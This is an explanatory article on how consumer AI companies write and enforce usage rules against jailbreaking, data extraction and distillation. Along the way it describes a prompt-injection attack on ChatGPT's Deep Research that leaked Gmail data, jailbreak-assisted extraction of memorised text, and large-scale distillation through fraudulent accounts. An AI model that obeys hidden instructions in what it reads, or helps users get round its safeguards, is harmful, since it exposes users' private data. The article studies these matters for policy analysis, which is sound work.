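# Acceptable-use rules for consumer AI tools: prohibiting jailbreaking, data extraction and fraud, and enforcing the rules

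## What acceptable-use rules are and who enforces them

A usage policy, or acceptable-use policy, is a company's public list of what people may not do with its AI service. Consumer AI companies use these policies to forbid, among other things, defeating a model's safeguards, taking data the user has no right to, and committing fraud. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each publish one. To enforce them, both companies train their models to refuse certain requests, use automated checks to block others, and can close the account of someone who keeps trying.

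The policy binds users because it is part of a contract. Anyone who uses the Claude app accepts Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), "a contract between you and Anthropic" that includes the usage policy. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) bind ChatGPT users in the same way, and require them to follow both the usage policy and all applicable laws. The main penalty also comes from the contract. OpenAI may suspend or terminate an account, without going to court first, if it determines that the user broke the terms or the policy, or that the use could harm OpenAI, its users or anyone else. A user who objects can appeal to OpenAI and then, in most cases, go to arbitration. As far as the law allows, OpenAI limits its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service over the previous twelve months.

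### Policy, law and trained behaviour

OpenAI describes the rules in its *Usage policies* (2026) as "no substitute for legal requirements", but some of them go further than the law. OpenAI bars the use of its services for real-money gambling and academic dishonesty, even where local law allows them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits erotic chats. It also prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", which a criminal code would be unlikely to cover.

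Using one of these services to break the law usually breaks the contract too, because both companies' terms require users to obey the law. A fraudster who uses Claude to draft a fake bank letter, for example, violates both the law and the policy. The company can take away the fraudster's account, while prosecution is up to the state.

A model's refusals do not match the acceptable-use policy exactly, because the model learns what to refuse in training, and training reproduces the policy imperfectly. For example, a student can ask Claude for an essay on the causes of the First World War and hand it in as original work. Nothing in the request reveals the plan, so Claude writes the essay, and the student breaks Anthropic's rule against submitting AI-assisted work without permission or attribution. Safety mechanisms can also block legitimate work. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns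 that they cannot tell malicious intent from legitimate need, and gives the examples of police analysts who review threats and healthcare providers who process notes from crisis interventions. Anthropic tells users that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

Jailbreaking means deliberately wording or arranging input so that a model produces what its safeguards exist to prevent. Prompt injection means placing instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that it follows them instead of instructions from its user or operator. The user is normally the one who jailbreaks a model, but is often the victim of a prompt injection. A safety classifier is a separate automated check that scores inputs, outputs or the model's internal state for signs of misuse. An older version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* defines it as an algorithm that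 assigns a type of harm and a level of confidence. The classifier only produces a score, and another part of the system acts on it. A suspension is a temporary loss of access to an account, and a ban is a permanent one.

### Four routes to a model

Who can enforce a policy depends on how the consumer reached the model. The model provider runs the model, and the platform is the company whose product the consumer uses. The platform may be the provider itself or one of the provider's customers.

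A consumer who uses ChatGPT or the Claude app has one contract, with the company that provides the app. That company also writes the rules, trains the model, runs the classifiers and manages the account, so it can act against a user without anyone else's cooperation.

People can also use a model through another company's app. A retailer's shopping assistant, for example, may well run on a model that the retailer pays for by the request and reaches through an API, which lets one company's software call another's. The model provider's contract is then with the retailer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover services that "are not for consumer use", though a business may build them into products for its own users. Under the business terms of xAI, which makes the Grok models, this arrangement creates no direct contract between xAI and the people who use the customer's product.

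Anthropic nonetheless says its usage policy applies to everyone who submits inputs, including the users of products built on Claude. It has no contract with those users, so it holds the business responsible. Under the commercial terms, both the business and its users must comply, and Anthropic may suspend the business's access if any one user does not. The business must also defend Anthropic against lawsuits over its users' violations and pay any judgment against Anthropic. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes the customer responsible for everything its end users do, but has a more targeted remedy. OpenAI can ask the customer to suspend the offending end user's account, and may suspend the account itself if the customer is slow to act. A platform that wants to be able to remove a troublesome shopper therefore needs its own terms with that shopper.

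Cloud services add another company to the chain. AWS rents out models from many developers through its Bedrock service, and consumers usually reach them through an app that another business has built there. The contracts vary by model. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic is the seller of Claude, so a business that uses Claude on Bedrock accepts Anthropic's commercial terms. AWS sells OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, under OpenAI's licence and a usage policy. Amazon also offers newer, closed OpenAI models on Bedrock, such as GPT-6 Astra.

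Cloud companies that sell access to other companies' models do some of the enforcement. Under the current version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS reserves the right to look for breaches of the model providers' policies as well as its own terms. It keeps traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days if a classifier has flagged it. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it generally keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may read what a classifier flags. AWS does not share these stored conversations with the model providers, so the providers cannot read the evidence that someone broke their rules. AWS can suspend customers that break the rules or ignore its questions. Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, describes a similar process in *Abuse monitoring*. It emails the customer once confirmed abuse reaches a threshold, normally allows time to explain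 or fix the problem, and may then suspend or terminate access.

The last route is an intermediary such as OpenRouter, which passes requests from many customers to model providers without building its own product around them. Under OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026), the user's contract is with OpenRouter, but the user also agrees to follow the terms of every model they call and to make their own customers follow them. OpenRouter can cut off a user's access to a model if it reasonably believes the user has broken that model's terms, or if the provider asks it to. It then leaves the user to resolve the matter with the provider.

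### One request and the places it can stop

Suppose a retailer has built a shopping assistant on a provider's model through the API, and a user asks it for a notice that looks as if it came from a bank, planning to send it to strangers. Anthropic forbids using its models to create content for phishing (using fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money), and OpenAI forbids fraud, scams and impersonation. At least five things could stop this user, but no single company controls all of them.

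The retailer has the first chance to catch misuse. AWS advises companies that build on its models to consider checking input themselves, which can identify problem content, problem users and patterns of misuse early. OpenAI gives developers moderation tools for the same purpose. A shopping assistant has an advantage over a general chatbot because its filter can reject a request for a bank notice as unrelated to shopping, without having to recognise it as fraud.

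If the request gets through, the model may refuse it. A refusal by itself doesn't close the account, and the user can ask again. The model can judge the request only from the conversation. A bank employee preparing a fraud-awareness course might ask for the same notice in almost the same words, so a model that refuses the fraudster may well refuse the trainer too.

The provider's safety classifier works separately from the model's judgment. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes detection models that flag harmful content and prompt filters that may block the model's response when content is flagged. These filters can act before the model answers, though the order varies between systems. Anthropic may also apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly break the policy, and remove them after a period with few or no violations. The company says these features "are not failsafe"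 and will sometimes flag harmless content or miss harmful content.

If all of this fails and the user gets the notice, the provider can still find the exchange afterwards. According to *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), OpenAI identifies suspect content with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing files with digital fingerprints of known material), takes reports from users and outsiders, and may have staff review what its systems flag. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* gives a similar account. Review comes too late to stop the first notice, but it can cover more than one conversation, and a single request for a bank notice is much easier to explain away than twenty requests that each name a different bank.

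The last stage of enforcement is action against a user's account. Anthropic says it may warn users or slow, limit, suspend or terminate their access. OpenAI can warn users or limit or terminate their access, and it considers legal requirements, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations. Neither company promises to try milder measures first.

On this route, however, the account that the provider can see belongs to the retailer. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* ties warnings for API customers to thresholds of violations across the customer's whole account, so one shopper's request might have little effect, but repeated violations could put the assistant at risk for every shopper. The retailer knows which shopper sent a request, but the provider may not unless the retailer attaches a safety identifier, a code that distinguishes users without revealing personal details.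 If the same person had used ChatGPT or the Claude app, they would not have had to get past a retailer's filter, and the provider could have acted directly against that person's account.

### From approving apps to monitoring them

At first, OpenAI's rules were mostly about which apps other companies could build on its models. The changelog at the foot of its usage policies records how that changed. In February 2021 OpenAI clarified that it would not permit tools for generating tweets or Instagram posts. The next month it added detailed requirements that it applied case by case. A revision in November 2021 mentions a list of uses that OpenAI would "almost always" approve, and by March 2022 the document included a process named "App Review", in which a developer described an app and OpenAI decided whether it could go ahead.

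OpenAI dismantled that system in about two weeks. On 25 October 2022 it told developers that they no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an app, provided they complied with its policies. On 9 November it dropped registration and said it would use "a combination of automated and manual methods" to watch for violations. Approval had delayed all developers, including honest ones. Monitoring removed the delay, but OpenAI would often learn of a bad use only after it had begun, and how well it enforced its rules would depend on how well it detected violations.

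The later entries mostly concern how the rules are organized. In February 2023, OpenAI merged its separate policies on use cases and content. In January 2024, it added more service-specific guidance, but on 29 October 2025 it adopted one set of policies for all its products.

The version in force since 20 November 2026 keeps that single set. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists clearer limits on distillation (training one model on another's outputs), clearer protections for children and teenagers, and clearer requirements for high-stakes uses. OpenAI also again requires advance approval for customers with national security or law enforcement uses and for intermediaries that give third parties direct access to its models. The summary gives no reason for the rule on intermediaries, but the chain of contracts suggests one, since an intermediary can stand between OpenAI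 and many users it has never dealt with. An app that only uses an OpenAI model to power its own features, like the retailer's shopping assistant, still does not need approval under the intermediary rule.

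## Writing the rule against jailbreaking

Usage policies already forbid most of what people use jailbreaks to obtain, such as malware and phishing messages, but most AI companies also have a separate rule against defeating their safeguards. The wording of these rules differs enough that the same act can break one company's rule but not another's.

OpenAI and Anthropic put the rule against jailbreaking in their usage policies. Google's version is in its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which covers the AI features of every Google product that refers to the policy. X, the social network that offers the Grok chatbot, added its version to its general terms of service on 15 January 2026. X's summary, *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), mentions only "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services". According to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share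 your private AI chats with everyone*, the terms count attempts to bypass platform controls as misuse, including through "jailbreaking" and "prompt engineering, or injection". X revised its terms again on 9 October 2026, but *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) lists no change to this rule.

People who use the separate Grok app have a contract with SpaceXSI, formerly xAI. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service - Consumer* (2026) exclude Grok on X, so the same chatbot comes with two different rules. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits users from circumventing safeguards unless they belong to an official red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) or have "official written consent". An earlier version, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, required only the company's "official blessing", which a user might have struggled to prove.

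Mistral, the French company behind the Le Chat assistant, has no rule on circumvention in its *Usage Policy* (2025). *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2025 Mistral's terms of service explicitly banned jailbreaking and reverse engineering (working out how a product is built by taking it apart or studying its behaviour). However, the terms may not have mentioned jailbreaking, because the paper's annotators were asked only about reverse engineering. The paper also reports no such ban at Google, even though Google forbids circumventing safety filters.

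| Service | Act | Intent | Attempts | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "circumventing our safeguards" | No requirement | Not in the clause | Case-by-case exceptions for specific partners |
| Anthropic | Bypassing or interfering with restrictions or guardrails | "Intentionally" | Not by name, but instructing the model may be enough | Prior authorisation |
| Google | Generating or distributing content that facilitates circumvention of safety filters | No requirement | Not in the clause | Discretionary exceptions, for example for scientific or artistic work |
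| X, as quoted by CryptoSlate | Bypassing platform controls | Implied by "attempts" | Yes | None in the quoted wording |
| Grok app, SpaceXSI | Circumventing safeguards | No requirement | Not in the clause | Official red team or written consent |
| Mistral | No rule in the usage policy | – | – | – |

### How the clauses differ

Anthropic's rule applies only to people who "intentionally" get past a guardrail, so it exempts someone whose oddly worded question slips through a filter by accident. It still applies to people who get past a guardrail on purpose but mean no harm. OpenAI's clause doesn't include the word "intentionally", so a user who got past a safeguard by accident would have to argue that "circumvents" implies intent. An arbitrator might agree.

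In other respects Anthropic's clause is broader than OpenAI's. It covers interfering with a guardrail as well as bypassing it, and its examples include "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs". Anthropic gives jailbreaking and prompt injection as illustrations, but a plain request for malware also fits those words. In a separate section, Anthropic forbids using its products to bypass the guardrails of other platforms, so a user who asks Claude to write jailbreaks for a rival's chatbot would break the policy even if every safeguard on Claude worked.

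Of these clauses, only Google's expressly covers distribution. Someone who uses Gemini, Google's chatbot, to write a jailbreak and then posts it online has distributed content that facilitates circumvention, even if they never use it.

OpenAI is inconsistent about attempts. Its general rule leaves them out, while the same policy tells users not to "attempt to extract protected reasoning", so a user could argue that the omission was deliberate. But OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes the company's policies as covering "attempts to circumvent our safeguards", which suggests that OpenAI does punish them. Google's clause also leaves out attempts, but its help page on the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* lists "attempts to circumvent safety protections" among the activities that Google looks for. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers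 models for developers of health software, is more explicit. It names attempts to get round safety filters and also uses the word "intentionally".

Anthropic's clause does not contain the word "attempt" either. But a user instructs the model by sending the message, so a jailbreak may break the rule even if the model refuses it.

Anthropic and SpaceXSI write permission into the rule itself, so a user can see that authorised testing is possible. OpenAI covers permission in a general section on approved uses, which says the company may grant exceptions to "specific partners" after considering the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. Each exception applies only to that partner and that use. OpenAI also bans "unsolicited safety testing", which mainly affects researchers. Google says it may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public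 benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Its policy gives no way to apply for one, so a user may have to break the rule before arguing for an exception.

### Why ban the method as well as the result

A ban on harmful output may not apply until a user has obtained some. If someone tries twenty times to get malware from a chatbot and the model refuses each time, then on a strict reading the user has not broken a rule against creating malware. A rule against attempts allows the company to close the account before an attempt succeeds.

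OpenAI already acts on attempts where the possible harm is severe. It says it revokes access when it detects someone trying to use its tools to plan violence. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* treats attempts to prompt a model for sexual material involving children as violations, and says the company monitors for them.

A company can forbid attempts to produce harmful content without a rule against jailbreaking. Mistral forbids any "attempt to generate" child sexual abuse material, and it could add the same words to its bans on fraud or weapons development. A rule against jailbreaking is useful mainly when the company can see the jailbreak but not its purpose. For example, a user may test a jailbreak on a harmless question, which only a rule against jailbreaking would prohibit, find that it works, and then use it to ask for malware or pass it on to someone who will.

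The safeguards are also one of the main ways companies enforce the rest of the policy. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Stanford CRFM's survey of AI developers' policies, found that many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide a model's training, partly to make policy violations less likely. Meta's list of the risks it wanted this training to reduce in Llama 2, for example, closely matched the usage policy in the model's licence. A successful jailbreak can therefore disable enforcement of many rules at once.

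Repeated attempts can also be evidence of intent, which matters most under Anthropic's wording. They are stronger evidence than a single request but still weak by themselves, because an honest user who has been blocked by mistake will also try again. How the user rewords the request is more useful evidence. An honest user usually adds detail about what they want and why, while someone trying to defeat a safeguard usually makes the purpose harder to see.

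A more practical advantage, according to CryptoSlate, is that the clause gives X a contractual basis for acting against people who try to defeat its AI safeguards. X's terms also contain older-style security rules. *You are prohibited from attempting to gain unauthorized access*, Dr_Jeff's entry on the terms-rating site ToS;DR, quotes one that bans testing a system's vulnerability or circumventing "any security or authentication measures". It isn't obvious that a model's refusal counts as a security measure, so a user could dispute a suspension under that rule more easily than under one that names jailbreaking.

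### Vague rules and unstated penalties

None of these clauses defines a safeguard. A user cannot tell from OpenAI's wording whether a polite refusal from the model counts as one, or whether only a hard block by a filter does. X's wording is especially awkward because "prompt engineering" is the ordinary name for wording a request carefully to get a better answer. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, describes the clause as covering prompt engineering when it is "intended to override safety controls". On that reading, X does not ban careful prompts in general, but it has to infer a user's purpose to decide whether they broke the rule.

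Two groups of researchers have compared AI companies' terms closely. Pandit and colleagues studied the terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT from the position of a consumer in the EU. They used archived copies of 21 documents as they stood on 6 November 2025 and wrote 59 questions, including which inputs and outputs a company prohibits, who is liable for them, and what happens after a violation. Two annotators separately answered the questions for each service. In 86 cases, they gave different answers or one recorded something the other did not, and they resolved these cases with an adjudicator who had experience of legal terms.

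All six companies said that a violation could lead to suspension or termination. Pandit and colleagues found that none gave clear criteria for how serious a violation was, or said which violations would lead to which penalty. Anthropic's terms also allowed it to degrade the service, without explaining what that meant. Every company made users solely responsible for what the model produced. The researchers argue that users can't meet this responsibility, because they can't see how the filters work and can do little about an unwanted answer except change the prompt.

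The study covered only documents that form part of the contract, so it left out help pages, where companies often explain enforcement. Google, for example, says on its help page that repeated violations may lead to restrictions on users' access to its AI products or on their Google account. It doesn't say how many violations it takes or which restriction will follow. Mistral has since set a definite penalty for one type of violation. Under its current usage policy, which took effect three weeks after the date of the archived copies, it will terminate the accounts of people who generate or try to generate child sexual abuse material.

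Companies' terms leave out even broad levels of severity, so a user who pastes in a jailbreak once, out of boredom, can't tell whether to expect a warning or a permanent ban. Companies have a reason to keep exact thresholds private, since some users would stay just below them if they knew them, but that doesn't explain why the terms leave out broad levels too.

The other study, *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026), covered Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The researchers collected the companies' terms in November 2025 and coded them by subject. They started with Anthropic's clauses because these were the most extensive, matched the other companies' clauses to them, and added anything Anthropic's terms lacked. Of the 15 categories in their summary, only four appeared in all five sets of terms: illegal activity, incitement to violence or hatred,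 child safety, and platform abuse, which often included breaching guardrails. Starting with Anthropic's clauses may have made the other companies' terms seem less extensive than they are, but it would not explain why all five had a rule on platform abuse.

Davidson and colleagues mainly object that the terms are "highly specific yet vague", which leaves researchers guessing whether their work is allowed. They conclude that the terms would prohibit independent research into how easily people can breach a model's guardrails. This overstates Anthropic's restrictions, because the company allows such work with prior authorisation, though a researcher who needs its permission is not fully independent of it. Davidson and colleagues did not examine which violations led to which penalties.

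### Curiosity and embarrassment

Many people try jailbreaks without wanting anything dangerous. PiunikaWeb reported that Reddit had banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum with more than 229,000 members, shortly before X's new terms took effect. According to the site, people in 2022 mostly used jailbreaks to get ChatGPT to tell jokes it was supposed to refuse. Later, some did it for research and others to produce material that broke platforms' rules. The membership figure doesn't show how many people had each of these reasons. PiunikaWeb also suggests that the platforms were coordinating, but its only evidence is that they acted at about the same time.

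Anthropic says that a block alone does not indicate a violation. This protects a curious person who asks one strange question, but leaves open whether asking again in different words would be a violation. Anthropic also says it may act if it *suspects* a violation, so a user could lose access before anyone has established what they intended.

A company could also use the rule against someone who had only embarrassed it. If a user gets a chatbot to produce something absurd or dangerous and posts a screenshot, the company can call the post proof of circumvention and close the account. The public would learn less about how well the safeguards work. AI Now Institute's *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* quotes Sarah Myers West, the institute's co-executive director, as saying that AI companies "should not be exempted from scrutiny". She was arguing for stronger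 testing before release, but a company that can ban users for publishing failures is protected from some scrutiny after release.

A clear exception for people who report failures responsibly would help more with this problem than removing the jailbreaking clause, because users could cite the exception in an appeal. Without the clause, SpaceXSI, for example, could still remove a critic, because it reserves the right to withdraw access for any reason, or for none where the law permits.

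### Three borderline cases

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together. The chatbot refuses to answer, and the patient asks again, explaining that a doctor prescribed both and that the pharmacy is closed. Health questions are common enough for this to matter. Davidson and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness.

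The patient probably hasn't broken Anthropic's rule. They sought a different answer by giving the model accurate information, and a safe answer about medicines is not a harmful output. If they had falsely claimed to be a nurse, Anthropic would have a better case for calling the question an intentional bypass. Anthropic also has special requirements for medical recommendations, including a review by a qualified person, but exempts general information about how a treatment works. OpenAI's rule on licensed advice covers people who build or offer AI tools for others, so it does not apply to the patient. Only its rule against "circumventing our safeguards" could apply, if OpenAI treated the second question as a way around the refusal. Google's example of circumvention is "manipulating the model to contravene our policies", and nothing in its policy bans an accurate answer about medicines.

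Mistral's policy can confuse users about which subjects are allowed, rather than about whether they may reword a request. It forbids using Mistral's products to provide professional advice without proper qualification, and its examples include "any form of health-related guidance". The rule seems to be meant for people who advise others, but a cautious patient could easily read it as a ban on asking about their health. A company could avoid most of this confusion by stating that users may rephrase a request or add truthful context after a refusal.

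The next user is a novelist who wants a villain to explain how he poisoned a rival. The model refuses, so the novelist says the request is for a book. Of these companies, only Google has a general exception for artistic work, and it says only that it "may" apply it. Anthropic exempts clearly disclosed fiction from its rule on impersonation and forbids sexualising minors even in fictional settings, but neither provision covers a scene about poisoning. OpenAI's policy has no exception for fiction, and its exceptions for specific partners are unlikely to help an individual novelist much.

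The outcome should depend on what the novelist asks for. A frightening speech that leaves out the chemistry is not a harmful output, but a working recipe is as dangerous in a novel as anywhere else. If the novelist keeps asking for exact quantities after the scene is finished, the book no longer explains the request, and Anthropic could reasonably treat the fiction as a pretext. A rule that prohibited fictional framing by itself would also prohibit the frightening speech.

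The last user copies a jailbreak prompt from a forum, pastes it into a chatbot for fun and asks for a rude joke. This is the hardest case to defend under the current wording, though probably the least harmful. The word "intentionally" in Anthropic's rule doesn't help the user, who meant to get past the safeguards and had no authorisation. They could argue that a rude joke is not a harmful output, but Anthropic gives harmful outputs only as an example of what the rule covers. X's rule names jailbreaking and includes attempts, so the user would break it even if Grok refused. On the Grok app, the user would break SpaceXSI's rule if the prompt worked. If Grok refused, they could argue that they hadn't broken the rule, because the clause mentions only circumvention. The same is true of OpenAI's clause, although OpenAI's own description of the rule includes attempts. Under Mistral's usage policy,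 the joke would be a problem only if its content broke another rule, for example by promoting hatred.

A company that wants to stop people from testing jailbreaks for later use has good reason to apply the rule to this user too, because it can't yet tell them apart. It can make the penalty fit the harm by warning the user first and restricting the account only if the attempts continue. Google's published approach comes closest to this. Google says it notifies users when it confirms a violation, and it mentions restrictions only for repeated violations.

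## Writing the rules against data extraction

People also use jailbreaks to extract information that a service is supposed to withhold. Companies' policies describe several kinds of extraction in similar words, although the victims differ. A user may seek other people's personal data, or try to make a model reveal hidden text, either the platform's instructions or the reasoning the model writes before answering. A rival company may collect a model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation.

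These kinds of extraction need separate rules. A shopper who gets a retailer's assistant to recite its instructions has not harmed other shoppers, and a lab that collects millions of answers about programming may never see a stranger's address. OpenAI and Anthropic each have separate clauses on personal data and on training, and OpenAI has another on reasoning.

| What someone takes | OpenAI | Anthropic |
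|---|---|---|
| Other people's personal data | No "attempts to compromise the privacy of others" | Users may not "gain access without permission to private information" |
| A platform's hidden instructions | No specific clause | No specific clause |
| A model's hidden reasoning | No attempts to "extract protected reasoning" by unauthorised access, reverse engineering or circumvention | No specific clause |
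| Outputs, to train another model | No training material for models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" OpenAI's | Users may not "use outputs to train an AI model" without prior authorisation |

### How far each clause reaches

OpenAI's privacy rule covers attempted violations, and its examples include profiling people and distributing their private information without authorisation. Anthropic's rule also forbids soliciting private information, so asking Claude for a stranger's medical records may break it even if Claude doesn't have them. Both rules apply wherever the data comes from, so someone who uses ChatGPT to build a profile of a former partner from private messages breaks OpenAI's rule even though they took no data from OpenAI.

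A system prompt is the set of hidden instructions a platform gives a model. A retailer might use one to tell its shopping assistant which subjects to avoid. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's usage policy mentions system prompts, but Anthropic counts "confidential or proprietary data" as private information, and a retailer could argue that its prompt qualifies. If the retailer had told the model to keep the prompt secret, the rules against circumventing safeguards might also apply, though OpenAI's refers to "our safeguards" and this one would be the retailer's. A platform that wants to protect its prompt should add a clause to its own terms. It should also keep passwords and customers' details out of the prompt, because a model may repeat anything it can read.

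A model's reasoning is valuable to competitors because a model trained on it can learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. OpenAI's clause prohibits only certain means of extracting that reasoning, so a user who copies a summary that ChatGPT displays has not broken it. To act against a user who extracted its models' reasoning, Anthropic would have to rely on its general rule against bypassing guardrails, or on the training rule if the user trained a model on that reasoning.

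The training clauses differ most. OpenAI's depends on what the new model is for, while Anthropic's covers any AI model. A shop owner who has ChatGPT label 500 customer emails, then uses the labels to train a small complaint filter, has not built a substitute for ChatGPT. Doing the same with Claude would require authorisation.

In other respects OpenAI forbids more. Its clause lists training tasks, scores, rankings and reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings where a model practises and earns rewards). It also applies to people who prepare this material for someone else, and to outputs collected for another purpose and later supplied for training. Anthropic's shorter wording leaves some of this open to argument. If a lab has Claude mark another model's answers and trains on the marks, the marks are outputs, so the rule seems to apply. If Claude only writes the software that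 runs the training, the lab has a better defence.

OpenAI's terms of use assign the user any rights the company has in an answer. A user can therefore own an answer and still break the contract by training a rival model on it. This makes "theft" an awkward word for distillation, at least when the user paid for the answers and gave a real name.

### How other people's data leaks

A user can extract a stranger's data only if the service has access to it. The model may have memorised the data in training, a fault may have mixed up two accounts, or someone may have connected the model to a mailbox or file store that an attacker can manipulate.

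Models sometimes memorise passages from their training text and can repeat them word for word. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages, some containing real people's contact details. They warned that blocking the prompt they used would leave the memorised text in the model.

Later models have the same weakness. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed Ahmed, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues recovered most of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, and nearly all of it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after a jailbreak. GPT-4.1 produced about 4% and then refused to continue. Personal data such as a private address may be much harder to recover than a famous copyrighted novel, because it appears in training data far less often. Refusals and output filters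 can keep memorised text from reaching users, but the surest fix is to remove personal data before training. OpenAI also lets users opt out of having their conversations used to train its models, which helps a little.

A mix-up between accounts can expose users' data regardless of what the model learned. In March 2023, a bug in a software library let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and may have exposed payment details of about 1.2% of the subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, fixed the bug and added checks that the data it returned belonged to the user requesting it.

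Asana, which makes work-management software, had a similar fault in 2025. It had launched a server that let AI tools read its customers' projects, and in June it found a bug that could show one organisation's data to users at another. The bug potentially affected about 1,000 customers. Asana took the server offline for nearly two weeks and fixed the bug before restoring the service.

Attackers can use prompt injection to steal data once a model can read private files. In September 2025 the security company Radware described a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which could search a user's Gmail account. An attacker could send the user an email with hidden instructions. If the user later asked ChatGPT to go through the inbox, it could follow those instructions and send personal details from other messages to the attacker. Radware demonstrated the attack in its own tests and reported it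 privately, and OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware published its findings.

### What a rule can do about a leak

A rule against data extraction gives a company grounds to ban someone who tries to extract phone numbers a model has memorised, or who finds a mix-up that exposes other users' data and keeps exploiting it. The rule would not have prevented the 2023 ChatGPT bug, which showed people strangers' conversation titles when they opened the site. It also would not deter the sender of a malicious email, who may have no account to lose and has probably never agreed to the policy.

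To prevent those leaks through engineering, a company can store each account's data separately and check who is asking each time it retrieves something. It can also limit an assistant to the folders a task requires and make it ask the user before sending anything to an outside address. Having to give approval makes the assistant less convenient, because people connect assistants to their mailboxes partly to avoid approving every step.

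A company also needs people who stumble on leaks to report them. Anthropic's rule on gaining access to private information does not include the word "intentionally", although its rule on jailbreaking does. A user who opens the app and finds a stranger's conversation could reasonably wonder whether they have broken the policy. If they reload the page to check whether it happens again, they start to look like someone exploiting the fault, and OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing might discourage them from checking at all. The leak may continue if they say nothing, but posting a screenshot to get the company's attention would expose the stranger to a much larger audience.

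OpenAI says it provides a simple way to report misuse, and Anthropic gives an email address for reporting inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs. Neither clearly covers a case where the tool shows a user a stranger's real conversation. To solve this, a company could publish a short notice in which it names a contact for exposed data, asks users to record the time without copying the other person's information, and promises not to punish anyone who reports promptly and stops looking.

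### Anthropic's distillation cases

Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts of rule-breaking by distillation. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic does object to covert, large-scale collection without permission, usually through accounts opened with false identities or stolen payment cards. It does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, so a Chinese lab that uses Claude has normally broken a rule before it trains a model.

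In that February announcement, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it wrote to two US senators about Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that develops the Qwen models. According to The Standard, Anthropic's letter attributed 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts to operators affiliated with Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June.

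In September, Anthropic again reported higher figures. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. This period overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two totals should not be added together. Anthropic says the operators collected Claude's reasoning and used it to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. They also used Claude to help develop reinforcement-learning environments. OpenAI's training clause would expressly forbid that use, but Anthropic's does not mention it.

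The case that most directly affected ordinary users involved Moonshot, which makes the Kimi chatbot. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Over one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. It saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them to train its own models.

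This exposed the customers' data to a company they had not chosen. One engineer was using Kimi to build an internal system for a large Chinese state-owned company, and the relayed requests contained internal code and working credentials from several companies. Another user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras. Anthropic could describe these cases only because the data had reached its own systems.

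Anthropic makes similar claims about DeepSeek, which it says relayed requests from selected users of coding tools. One batch included credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic also says Xiaomi answered users with its own model but later replayed their sessions through Claude to generate training data. Those sessions contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people.

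Anthropic is inconsistent about what the users knew. In its overview, it says labs rerouted requests without users' knowledge or permission, but in its account of Moonshot, it says it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers. If Moonshot did tell them, the privacy complaint is weaker, but the complaint about fraudulent accounts is unaffected.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed the data on deliberately, so this was not one of the usual leaks. Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale and proxying of Claude, which gives it grounds to close Moonshot's accounts. But Kimi's users have their contract with Moonshot and cannot easily tell which model is answering them. Their protection depends on Moonshot's privacy terms and whatever law applies.

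Some labs can collect Claude's answers to other people's requests. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes proxy services that resell access to models, record their customers' requests and sell the logs. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts, and that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. A usage policy is a weak tool against a buyer of transcripts, who may never have accepted it. OpenAI's clause at least covers users who supply outputs for training, and both companies can act against the reseller. According to Anthropic, SenseTime had also used Claude to write its training software, which gave Anthropic an account it could ban.

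### Why accounts have to be judged in groups

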